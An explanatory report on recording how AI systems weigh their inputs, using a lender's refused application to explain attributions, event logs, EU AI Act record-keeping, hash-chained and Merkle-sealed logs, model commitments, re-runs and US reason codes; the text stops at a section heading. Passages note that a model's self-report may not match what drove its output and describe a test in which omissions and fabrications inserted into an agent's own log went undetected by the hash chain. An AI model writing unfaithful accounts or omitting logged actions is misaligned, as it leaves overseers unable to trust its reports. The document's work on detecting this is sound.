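# Audit trails and self-reports of how AI systems group, rank and weigh their inputs

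## What it means to record how an AI system weighs its inputs

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct what a system received, did and put out. Banks keep audit trails for payments, and hospitals keep them for access to patient files. Researchers and officials have proposed audit trails for artificial intelligence (AI) that would also record how a system weighed its inputs, meaning which ones had the most influence, which ones it treated as alike, and in what order it placed them. Some of the proposed records are logs that ordinary software writes automatically, and others are statements that the AI model itself produces when asked.

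Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant, and the lender's files hold the application form, the time, the score and the cut-off that the score failed to reach. The lender can prove that the refusal happened and that nobody moved the cut-off afterwards, but it cannot tell the applicant whether the trouble was existing debts, a missed payment or a short time in the job. To do that, it would need either a measure of how much each input moved the score, or everything required to run the application again with one input changed. CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021), a guide from a British research centre on security threats, uses the example of a refused loan applicant who asks, "what if my outgoings were reduced by £x?" Changing or removing an input to see whether the output changes is a counterfactual test, which the lender can run only if it has kept the version of the model that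 made the decision.

### Weights, contributions and parameters

An input weight is how strongly an input influences an output. The easiest place to see one is a scorecard, a model that adds and subtracts points. Suppose the lender uses this one, and refuses anyone who scores below 60:

score = 150 + 4 × (years in current job) − 30 × (missed payments) − 2 × (debt repayments as a percentage of income)

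An applicant with two years in the job, one missed payment and 40% of income going on debts scores 150 + 8 − 30 − 80 = 48. The weight of a missed payment is −30 points for every applicant, and a list of such weights describes the lender's policy. An input's contribution is the amount it added to or took from one particular output. For someone who has never missed a payment, the weight is still −30 but the contribution is zero. A list of contributions therefore describes a single decision made under the policy.

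Contributions also depend on the starting point they are measured from. Measured from zero, debts took 80 points from this applicant and the missed payment took 30, so debts look like the main reason for the refusal. Suppose the average applicant spends 35% of income on debts and has 0.2 missed payments. Measured from that average, debts took only 10 points and the missed payment took 24, so the missed payment looks like the main reason. Both calculations are correct. A counterfactual test doesn't settle which reason is the "real" one either, since the applicant would have passed with debts at 34% of income and would also have passed without the missed payment. Even with a model that anyone can read, a record of "the main reason" means little unless it includes the comparison behind it.

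Many systems rank or group items as well as scoring them. A ranking orders items, usually by score, so only the differences between items affect it. If a lender uses this scorecard to sort a queue of applicants who have all been in their jobs for two years, job length cannot change the order, however large its weight. A cluster is a group of items that a system treats as similar by some measure of distance. A lender might divide applicants into clusters and then apply a separate scorecard to each, so that an applicant's cluster determines which weights apply to them. The distance measure also has weights, so counting age twice as heavily as income would move some people from one cluster to another.

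The word "weight" has a second meaning that causes a good deal of confusion. A neural network is a model made of many small calculating units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Engineers call the stored numbers parameters, and also weights. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) asks staff about "the parameters and weights you have chosen" as they refine a system, and appears to mean these stored numbers. They are not input weights, as a single unit is enough to show. Let a unit compute a penalty as follows, where "max" means that a negative sum counts as zero:

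penalty = max(0, 20 × (missed payments) + (debt percentage) − 50)

For a person with debts at 20% of income, one missed payment leaves the penalty at zero. At 40% it raises the penalty by 10 points, and at 60% by 20 points. Anyone can read the parameters, which are 20, 1 and −50, but none of them is the weight of a missed payment, because the effect of a missed payment depends on the debts. The average effect over many people would vary with the people chosen. A working network passes the outputs of such units through many more layers of units and can have billions of parameters, so the influence of each input comes to depend on all the others. The result is an opaque model, which means that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output by reading its parameters.

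### Forms of record

Proposals for recording how a system weighs its inputs draw on six kinds of material.

- An event log is the part of an audit trail that software writes automatically: inputs, versions, settings, outputs and times.
- Readable weights are input weights that stand openly in the model, as they do in the scorecard.
- A computed attribution, usually called a feature attribution, is a calculation that divides a model's output among its inputs.
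- A record of grouping lists which items the system put in which cluster, and by what measure of distance.
- A self-report is a statement by the model itself about what influenced its output, for example that the missed payment counted most.
- A written explanation gives reasons for an output in prose, sometimes as a chain of steps that the model generates before its answer.

An event log and a self-report can be stored in the same file, but they are different kinds of evidence. Software outside the model writes the log by copying values as they go in and come out, so the log's accuracy does not depend on how the model works. A self-report is itself an output of the model. If a model refuses a request and then explains why, the same network produces both the refusal and the explanation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation behind the refusal.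 An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what actually drove the output, and researchers have to measure it by experiment. Storing a self-report in a secure, time-stamped log proves that the model produced those words at that time, but does not make them more faithful.

### Rule traces in expert systems

People have wanted such records for about fifty years. In the 1970s, a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program to advise physicians on infections, using several hundred if-then rules drawn from medical experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history of its work on explanation, traces MYCIN's explanations back to a debugging aid. In 1973, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule the program was currently trying, in programming code. His colleagues saw that a physician could use the same display if it appeared in English.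 Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, describes a medical consultation program that explains its reasoning when a physician types WHY or HOW. In one consultation the program asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying: given three facts already established about the organism, if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. The physician then types HOW to find out where one of those facts came from, and the program cites the physician's own answer to question 11. Both commands relied on what the team called a history tree, which recorded each goal the program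 had pursued, the rules it had tried, whether each succeeded, and why any of them failed. The .8 was a certainty factor, a stated weight that the program used in its calculations to represent how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise were definitely true.

MYCIN reasoned only by applying rules, so its history tree was both a log of events and a faithful account of how the program reached its conclusion. With an opaque model, a log of events doesn't also show how the model reached its conclusion.

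Even so, the traces disappointed William Clancey, who had worked on them. When he tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in a program for teaching medical students, he found that they left out a lot. One rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but no part of MYCIN contained that fact. The order in which the program considered rival diagnoses often had no medical basis, because it tried rules in the order someone had typed them in. According to Clancey, the certainty factors in rules about causes generally mixed the strength of the evidence with a judgement of how important it was to consider the disease when choosing treatment. A physician reading a high number therefore could not tell whether the evidence was strong or the disease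 too dangerous to overlook.

### Flight recorders for robots

Roboticists came to the question through accident investigation. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of a flight data recorder to store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need such a record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) made a stronger claim, that a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made an incorrect decision. This is plausible for the design the paper discusses, a robot with a separate "ethical governor" whose internal states an investigator could interpret, but much less plausible for a neural network, whose internal states are long lists of numbers with no agreed interpretation.

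*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft technical standard for a device that records a robot's decisions, "ideally" with reasons. The draft provides a field for a decision code and a short text giving the reason, but the field is optional, like nearly all the others that hold operating data. The robot's own controller must supply the contents. The recorder can record when the text arrived but cannot check whether it is true.

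In this design, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The draft also lists as a benefit that the record could help a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" In a footnote, Winfield and colleagues concede that the two aims conflict, because the control system would have to read its own recorder to answer, and the recorder would then no longer be passive.

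### The defence and intelligence case

By the mid-2010s, the most capable AI systems no longer ran on rules that anyone could print. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, announced a four-year programme on explainable AI, to begin in May 2017. DARPA, as quoted in Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself*, attributed the difficulty of explaining AI partly to "AI's success", because the newer methods worked better than the older, more legible ones but relied on internal representations that people found harder to explain.

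In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, drafted a principle that AI should be "traceable", meaning that "technical experts" should have an appropriate understanding of how the systems work. The version that the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020 replaced the technical experts with "relevant personnel", a wider group that could include commanders and operators. Both versions call for auditable methodologies, data sources and documentation, which show where a system came from, but neither calls for a record of what influenced a particular output. A narrower Pentagon instruction on AI-assisted software development, in force since September 2026, likewise requires teams to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

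Practice has lagged behind even that. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

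Intelligence analysts have a more specific need, because their work consists largely of weighing sources against one another. Without some record, an analyst who receives a conclusion that software has fused from dozens of sources cannot tell whether it rests on five independent sensors or on one, or whether two agreeing reports go back to the same informant. In April 2020, Terry Busch, a division chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, asked how users would learn to trust "machine-based confidence" when the fusion was completely automatic. Nextgov's *Opening up DOD's AI black box* describes one way the Pentagon studied the problem. Officials asked human and AI analysts to locate an object such as a ship, then took away their sources step by step and watched how the findings and the stated confidence changed. Although nobody involved spoke of input weights, the experiment was a counterfactual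 test of them. A known weakness of such a test is that if two sources carry the same information, removing only one changes nothing, so both can look unimportant even when the conclusion depends on having at least one of them.

The U.S. Intelligence Community framework includes two questions for staff that require quite different records. The first is whether an auditor could tell which iteration of a model used which data and produced which outputs. A good event log can answer that. The second is what to tell a reader of an intelligence report who asks, "How do you know this?" An event log answers that only in part, and logging the analyst's work more fully would not help much. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes this fuller logging, arguing that a searchable, auditable log of the analysis should replace the finished report as the main product. Such a log would preserve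 each step the analyst took with the AI tools, but it would not make it any clearer what happened inside a tool at any one step.

For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed officials across the British government and ran a simulated exercise with senior officials. Decision-makers were more willing to trust an AI system's conclusion when it was supported by sources that people could interpret and that did not involve AI. Without a record of how the AI weighed its inputs, they checked its answer instead, which works only when there is another way to reach that answer.

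### What a record could establish

The lender's refusal can raise three separate questions. Did the system receive this application, run this version of the model and return a score of 48? Did the missed payment lower the score, and if so, by how much, and compared with what? Is it sound to judge borrowers by missed payments, given how similar borrowers have repaid? The third question calls for validation, which means establishing that a model's method is sound for its intended use, beyond showing that it ran as recorded.

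Any record of how an AI system weighs its inputs, whether software or the model wrote it, should be judged by which of three things it can establish: what happened, why it happened, or that the method was sound. In MYCIN, one trace established the first two together, and Clancey's tetracycline rule shows that it could do so without establishing the third. With an opaque model, a complete log of inputs and outputs can show what happened but leave the influence of every input unknown. Good results don't show that the method was sound either. The U.S. Intelligence Community framework warns that AI can reach the expected outcome "despite using inappropriate criteria", and a lender whose model predicts defaults well may still be relying on something it would never defend in public.

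## Event logs: what is recorded, how it is protected, and what a re-run shows

The lender's scorecard barely needs a log, because anyone with the application form and the formula can recalculate the score. An opaque model requires a much more detailed record. Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a system built around a language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. For each application, search software ranks the documents in the applicant's file and the lender's policy manual, then passes the top three to the model along with the form. The model returns a score, a recommendation and a one-sentence summary, and a loan officer makes the decision. The same applicant again scores 48 against a cut-off of 60.

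### One entry in the lender's log

With invented values, a complete entry for that decision could look like this:

| Field | Logged value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 20,417; 14 December 2027, 10:32:07 UTC | Which decision is this, and when did it happen? |
| Input | Form: 2 years in job, 1 missed payment, debts at 40% of income | What did the system receive? |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with a fingerprint of its parameter file | Which model produced the output? |
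| Instructions | Full text of the instructions to the model | What task did the model receive? |
| Settings | Temperature 0, random seed 7, cut-off 60 | Under what conditions did the system run? |
| Documents passed to the model | 1. Lending policy, section 4 (0.91); 2. March bank statement (0.84); 3. Employer's letter (0.62) | Which evidence reached the model, and in what order? |
| Documents left out | 4. Applicant's letter about the missed payment (0.58) | What did the search find but not pass on? |
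| Output | Score 48; "refuse"; the summary sentence | What did the model return? |
| Reviewer's screen | Score, recommendation and summary; no documents opened | What did the loan officer see? |
| Final decision | Officer 88 confirmed the refusal at 10:33:20, with no changes | Who decided, and did they alter anything? |
| Hashes | Hash of entry 20,416; hash of this entry | Has anyone changed the log since? |

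The numbers beside the documents are ranking scores, not input weights. They measure how closely the search software matched each document to its query. The lending policy came first with 0.91, but the model may have relied mostly on the employer's letter. The applicant's letter about the missed payment came fourth, and the system passed on only three documents, so the letter cannot have affected the model's score unless another document repeated what it said. Ruling out a document's influence in this way is the only conclusion about influence that a log can firmly support.

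Many real logs would not show even that. Jankov and Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a company's connection to an AI service often records little beyond the inputs and outputs. Such a log omits the model version, the instructions and documents the model worked from, and the cut-offs and later processing that shaped the result. A lender with such a log would have the form and the refusal, but no sign of the applicant's letter.

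The row for the reviewer's screen reflects a more recent demand. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail from a "decision trail", which would also preserve what the human reviewer saw and what they accepted, edited or rejected. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for compliance where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. In the entry above, the officer confirmed the refusal after 73 seconds without opening a document. That gives an auditor a reason to ask about the review, though it doesn't prove the officer was careless.

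Some lists of log fields include items that logging software cannot record directly. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, includes a field for "model reasoning", meaning how the model made its decision. Software can copy a version number or a time, but an opaque model has no readable line of reasoning to copy, so the entry has to come from the model's own account or from a separate calculation.

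### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after sale and in use. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

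Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial rules already require.

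As the aai-institute notes in its guide to record-keeping, the Act generally does not specify which data to record, so a provider has to work that out from its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. For these systems, the Act requires a record of when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not expressly require a lender to log the ranking of documents.

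Technical standards should fill in some of the detail, but they are late. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC put their logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the logging standard had reached final draft, while a European companion standard had only just gone out for comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, still listed both as under development. A standards catalogue gives mid-2027 as the planned date for the European editions of both, which would leave providers about six months before the first deadline. Even after a harmonised standard is published, a company that follows it can't claim a presumption that it complies with the Act until the European Commission has reviewed the standard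 and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), the draft that went to the vote, lists what a log entry can contain: a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. Events that can trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests, suspected attacks, signs of bias and human interventions. An organisation must choose which events to log according to risk and justify its criteria in the system's documentation. According to the introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Anyone investigating an early decision may therefore lack a field that the developers added only after things went wrong.

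CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European companion, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A lender could pass that check without knowing whether the missed payment affected the decision, which shows how little Article 12 requires about reasons. The draft is stricter than the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

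### Who owes the explanation and who holds the evidence

When the applicant complains, EU law requires the lender to answer. But the lender may have only part of the evidence, because one company may have built the loan system, another may run the language model on its own servers, and a third may store the documents. If the model company updated its model on 13 December, the lender's log might still show the same product name, because that is the name the lender's software requested. Jankov and Piernot describe this as a gap between legal duty and technical visibility, where the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the records it needs.

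Articles 19 and 26(6) do not close this gap because they cover only the logs a company controls. The lender complies by keeping those logs, even if the decisive record is on a supplier's server. The same limit applies to the provider of the loan system. The company behind the underlying model may have no duty under Article 19, since that duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system.

A contract can require some of what the law doesn't. The lender could require its suppliers to return an exact version number with every output, announce changes in advance, and keep retired versions available for as long as applicants can appeal. The lender would still have to trust the suppliers to report the version number correctly, and applicants would have to trust the lender about everything else.

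### Making alterations detectable

If the log sits in an ordinary database, the lender could quietly edit entry 20,417 after the complaint. Tamper evidence lets an outsider detect such an edit but doesn't prevent it. The cryptography behind it is older than current AI systems, as *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) acknowledges.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share a hash. To protect a sequence of records, the logging software computes each hash from the previous hash and the new record:

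h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the i-th entry and h_i is its hash. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. If someone changes the output in record 1 from "refuse" to "approve", the stored h_1 no longer matches the record. If they also replace h_1, the stored h_2 no longer matches, because it was computed from h_1, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

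*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, numbers each row in sequence and writes the data in one fixed format before hashing, since a stray space would otherwise change the hash. To check the log, a program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or an altered row.

A forger who controls the entire database can still rewrite every hash after the altered entry so that the chain passes verification. A digital signature limits who can do this, because the signer marks the latest hash with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. But the lender holds the secret key, so it can also sign a rewritten chain. To detect this, an outsider needs a copy of an earlier hash, stored where the lender can't alter it. *aiAuthZ* therefore makes the latest hash available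 for copying to an outside store that accepts additions but no changes.

*Mandato* (2026), another system for controlling agents, seals records in batches. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash is left, called a Merkle root. An independent service then stamps the root with the time. In a batch of 1,024 records, the lender can prove that one record belongs to the batch by supplying that record and ten hashes. The applicant's representative can therefore check entry 20,417 without seeing the other 1,023 records. *Mandato*'s planned configuration would use time stamps from a provider qualified under EU law, which carry a legal presumption that the data are intact.

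Hashing the log takes little time. *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for recording AI-assisted work, logged about 44,600 events per second with its hash-chained recorder on a single processor core. This was 93 times slower than appending entries to a list in memory, but it comes to about 0.022 milliseconds per event. A call to a model or a search usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the hashing would add well under 1% to the time of such a step. These are the developers' own measurements, but the margin is large enough that a slower implementation would hardly change the conclusion. Storing full documents for years and controlling who can read them will probably cost a lender far more than the hashing.

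Stored documents also raise a privacy problem, because an applicant may have a right to have personal data erased while the log must stay unbroken. *aiAuthZ* hashes fingerprints of the contents and stores the encrypted contents separately, so the operator can destroy the contents and record the destruction as a new entry while the chain stays valid. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes evidence records made entirely of fixed-length fields such as hashes, which take little storage and reveal little. A fingerprint can confirm that a document produced later is the original, but it can't be used to recover a document that has been destroyed.

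### Entries that never reach the log

A hash chain can protect only the events entered in it. *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy filter for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, keeps a hash-chained log. Its documentation says the check accepts an empty log or one with its latest entries cut off. Removing them leaves every remaining hash correct. An outside copy of the latest hash would expose the cut, but not an event that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a more elaborate system with time stamps on a public blockchain, lists completeness as a "non-goal". It guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, but not that every event reaches it.

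*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an AI agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Twenty-eight cases are too few to estimate how often outside logs succeed, but the hash chain's failure was not due to chance. An omitted event changes neither the signed entries nor the outside copies of their hashes, so a log with the omission looks exactly like an honest log from a system that never performed the action.

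According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an auditor may need only one authentic record of a forbidden action, and a complete list of what the system had permission to do, to show that the system broke its rules. Showing that it kept them requires independent records that would have shown any violation. Suppose the lender promises never to use applicants' social media posts. One signed entry listing such a post is enough to show that the promise was broken, but if the lender keeps the only log, a thousand entries without one don't establish that it was kept. Records from the company that supplies the posts would be better evidence.

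*Mandato* makes the stronger claim that an auditor can verify that the log is complete without trusting the operator. This is plausible for requests that pass through *Mandato*'s control point, which records every request it allows or blocks. The claim can't cover actions that reach their target by another route.

Entries can also go missing without any dishonesty. If the loan system releases a decision while the log entry exists only in working memory, a crash at that moment loses the entry, and the chain still passes verification because it never contained it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* focuses on this step and measures the path from the software's confirmation that it has saved a decision to the later recovery of that record. The obvious safeguard is to hold each decision until its entry is safely in storage, which adds some delay.

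### Proving which model ran

The entry for the refusal lists version 4.2, but anyone can type "4.2" into a field. To tie that label to specific parameters, the model company can publish a commitment, a hash computed from the model's parameters (usually mixed with a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses against it). The hash reveals nothing useful about the parameters, but the company can't later swap in different ones without changing it. An auditor with access to the parameter file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

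The company could still commit to an expensive model that has passed every test, answer the lender's requests with a cheaper one, and write the expensive model's hash in the log. An auditor could re-run the case on the committed model, but the company may refuse to hand over parameters that cost a great deal to produce. A zero-knowledge proof gets around this by convincing a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that there are parameters that match the published commitment, and that running the model with them on this input gives this output.

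To make such a proof, the company first rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of simple equations, usually after rounding the model's numbers to a form the mathematics can handle. It then runs the model on the application and keeps every intermediate value. Special software uses those values to produce a compact proof that all the equations hold and that the parameters are the ones the company committed to. The lender or an auditor checks the proof using only the commitment, the input and the output.

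Producing the proof takes many times more computing than running the model, because the software must account for every step of the calculation in cryptographic form. Hashing a log entry takes very little computing by comparison. A lender using a small credit model with a few dozen inputs might reasonably prove every decision. For a large language model, it would be more practical to prove a random sample or only the disputed cases, provided the company had to commit to its outputs before it knew which ones an auditor would choose.

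The same technique can cover an explanation. If the lender uses a formula to divide the score among the inputs, it can prove that it applied that formula to the committed model and did not invent a more acceptable answer for the applicant. The proof does not show whether the formula is a good one, so a misleading formula still gets a valid proof if the lender applies it correctly. A proof of the output also does not show that the missed payment on the form really happened, or that the committed model was fit to judge borrowers.

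### Running the case again

A log is much more useful if the lender can repeat the decision from it. The re-run has to use the same parameters, the same instructions, and the same form and documents in the same order. The documents have to be the versions from 14 December, so a link to a policy page that someone has since revised isn't enough. The settings and software versions also have to match, and preferably the type of chip should too. Destroying an entry's contents to protect privacy therefore makes a re-run impossible, even though the chain stays valid. Losing the model also makes a re-run impossible, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require organisations to keep logs, but not to keep an old model in working order.

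Even with all of this in place, a language model may give a different answer, partly because the software normally adds randomness on purpose. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the software favours the likelier pieces, and a random seed fixes the sequence of random choices. At temperature 0, the software always takes the likeliest piece.

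The other cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they round too. Companies that serve many users group requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change how the chips divide up the additions. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a calculation. The difference usually goes unnoticed, but when two pieces of text are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

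Engineers can avoid this by fixing the order of the additions whatever the batch size, though the model then usually runs more slowly. A lender that runs the model on its own machines can require a fixed order, but one that rents access to a hosted model generally can't. Exact repetition is easier with ordinary rule-based software. *PerceptFence*, which uses no machine learning, produces bit-for-bit identical results when re-run on test data.

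Before changing anything, the lender should re-run the case as logged and check that the score is 48 again. If it is, the lender can run counterfactual tests, which provide information the log alone can't. It can remove the missed payment from the form, or add the applicant's letter, which fell just short of the top three, to see whether the explanation would have led to an approval. It can also put the employer's letter first and the lending policy last to see whether the model responds to the order of the documents as well as their content.

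If the lender can't get identical results, it can run each version many times and compare the refusal rates. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 97 runs out of 100, but in only 31 out of 100 when the missed payment is removed. The difference is 66 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so random variation is a very unlikely explanation. A single run of each version would be much weaker evidence, because even the original application avoids refusal in about 3 runs out of 100. The repeated runs would also show the applicant that the outcome depended slightly on luck, which can't be seen from a single log entry.

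A re-run can't show how the summary influenced the loan officer's decision, because the lender can't restore the officer's state of mind and try again with a different summary. An investigator will have only the record of what was on the screen.

### One log entry, two models

Without re-runs, an investigator has to draw conclusions from stored inputs and outputs. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues treat stored outputs of language models as evidence of how a system behaves, and expressly do not try to explain its internal mechanism. They asked people to rate 240 recorded prompts and responses, several of them about whether to engage or avoid another ship. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 on a common measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.13 on how openly a response showed its grounds. The exact values are uncertain because few pairs of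 raters had judged the same items. Even so, reading the outputs closely did not lead the raters to agree on what the responses were based on.

Even skilled, careful readers could not tell from this log entry how much the missed payment affected the score. The lender's original scorecard subtracted 30 points for a missed payment and 2 for each percentage point of debt, and gave this applicant 48. A second scorecard that subtracts 10 points for a missed payment and 2.5 for each percentage point of debt would also give 48 (150 + 8 − 10 − 100). The two log entries would differ only in the model's fingerprint and the hashes that depend on it. Yet without the missed payment, the applicant would score 78 on the first scorecard and get the loan, but 58 on the second and still be refused. An intact log can prove which inputs the model had and in what order it received them, but this proof would fit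 either scorecard.

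## Models with readable weights, and laws that require the weights to be stated

An investigator who can read both scorecards can tell them apart at once. Readable weights are less helpful for explaining what went wrong with a particular application, which is what refused applicants usually ask.

### Where the points come from

Working scorecards usually sort each input into bands and give each band a fixed number of points. Take card use, meaning the share of a credit card limit that someone has borrowed. It might earn 35 points below 10%, 25 points between 10% and 30%, and fewer above that. Developers derive the points from past loans. A statistical method called logistic regression estimates how much each band raises or lowers the odds of repayment, which are the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. The developers then convert the odds to a convenient scale:

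score = a + b × ln(odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the lender chooses the constants a and b. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so anyone can work out a score by adding up points. If b is about 14.4, every 10 extra points double the odds of repayment. For example, if 20 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at a score of 70, then 10 repay for each one who defaults at a score of 60. The regression is used to estimate the odds, and the lender sets the pass mark according to how much risk it is willing to take.

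### One refusal, two main reasons

Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 70 and awards up to 40 points for income, 25 for length of credit history and 35 for card use. An applicant gets 30, 5 and 25, 60 in total, so the lender refuses the loan. To find the main reason for the refusal, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each input from a reference level and looks for the largest gap. The table shows the gaps for three reference levels. The second and third are averages invented for this example.

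| Reference level (income, history, card use) | Income gap | History gap | Card use gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum points (40, 25, 35) | 10 | 20 | 10 | History |
| Average of applicants who just passed (33, 7, 32) | 3 | 2 | 7 | Card use |
| Average of all applicants (28, 14, 27) | −2 | 9 | 2 | History |

Compared with a perfect score, this applicant lost the most points for a short credit history. But people who barely qualified also had short histories, averaging 7 points out of 25, so history hardly distinguishes the applicant from them. The main difference is card use. Income can change the score more than any other input, yet it is not the main reason in any row.

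The lender can't avoid the choice by naming the input with the fewest points. Suppose it adds 20 points to every history band and subtracts 20 from every income band. Every total and every decision stays the same, but the applicant's points are now 10, 25 and 25, and income looks like the weakest input. The gaps in the table don't change, because the reference levels move by the same amount as the applicant's points.

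The applicant also can't tell from the main reason how to get the loan. If they raised their card-use score to the level of people who just passed, they would gain 7 points and still fail with 67. Ten more points on any single input would be enough. That would take full marks for income or card use, but only 15 out of 25 for history. History may take years to build, though, while someone with savings could pay off a card this month.

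### American refusal notices

US lenders have to choose a reference level whenever a scorecard leads them to refuse someone credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives them 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of the decision. A refused consumer is entitled to the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Lenders often pick the reasons from numbered standard phrases, which the industry calls reason codes.

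The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to match factors it actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, so if the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice must list it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

The commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant with either average in the table, or to use any method that gives substantially similar results to either. The lender could therefore lawfully put card use first or history first for the same person and the same scorecard. With only three inputs this might not matter much, since the notice could list them all. But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and with a scorecard of twenty inputs the choice of comparison could determine which four the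 applicant sees.

Regulation B does not require lenders to state the weights, the applicant's points or the pass mark, or to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender's notice can list "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short. An applicant who reads "card use" may have to guess whether the lender wanted them to use the card less or more.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain only the score. Under the commentary, listing them doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the refusal, so an applicant can properly receive two different lists of reasons for one decision.

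When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the commentary also says the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed, or from both parts if the score was borderline and a person then decided. The loan officer who confirmed a score of 48 in 73 seconds, without opening a document, seems to have added no factors of their own, so the reasons would have to come from the language model. The lender must still give accurate reasons, but neither of the commentary's methods can supply them, because both rely on average points for each factor and a language model doesn't award points by factor.

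### European rights to an explanation

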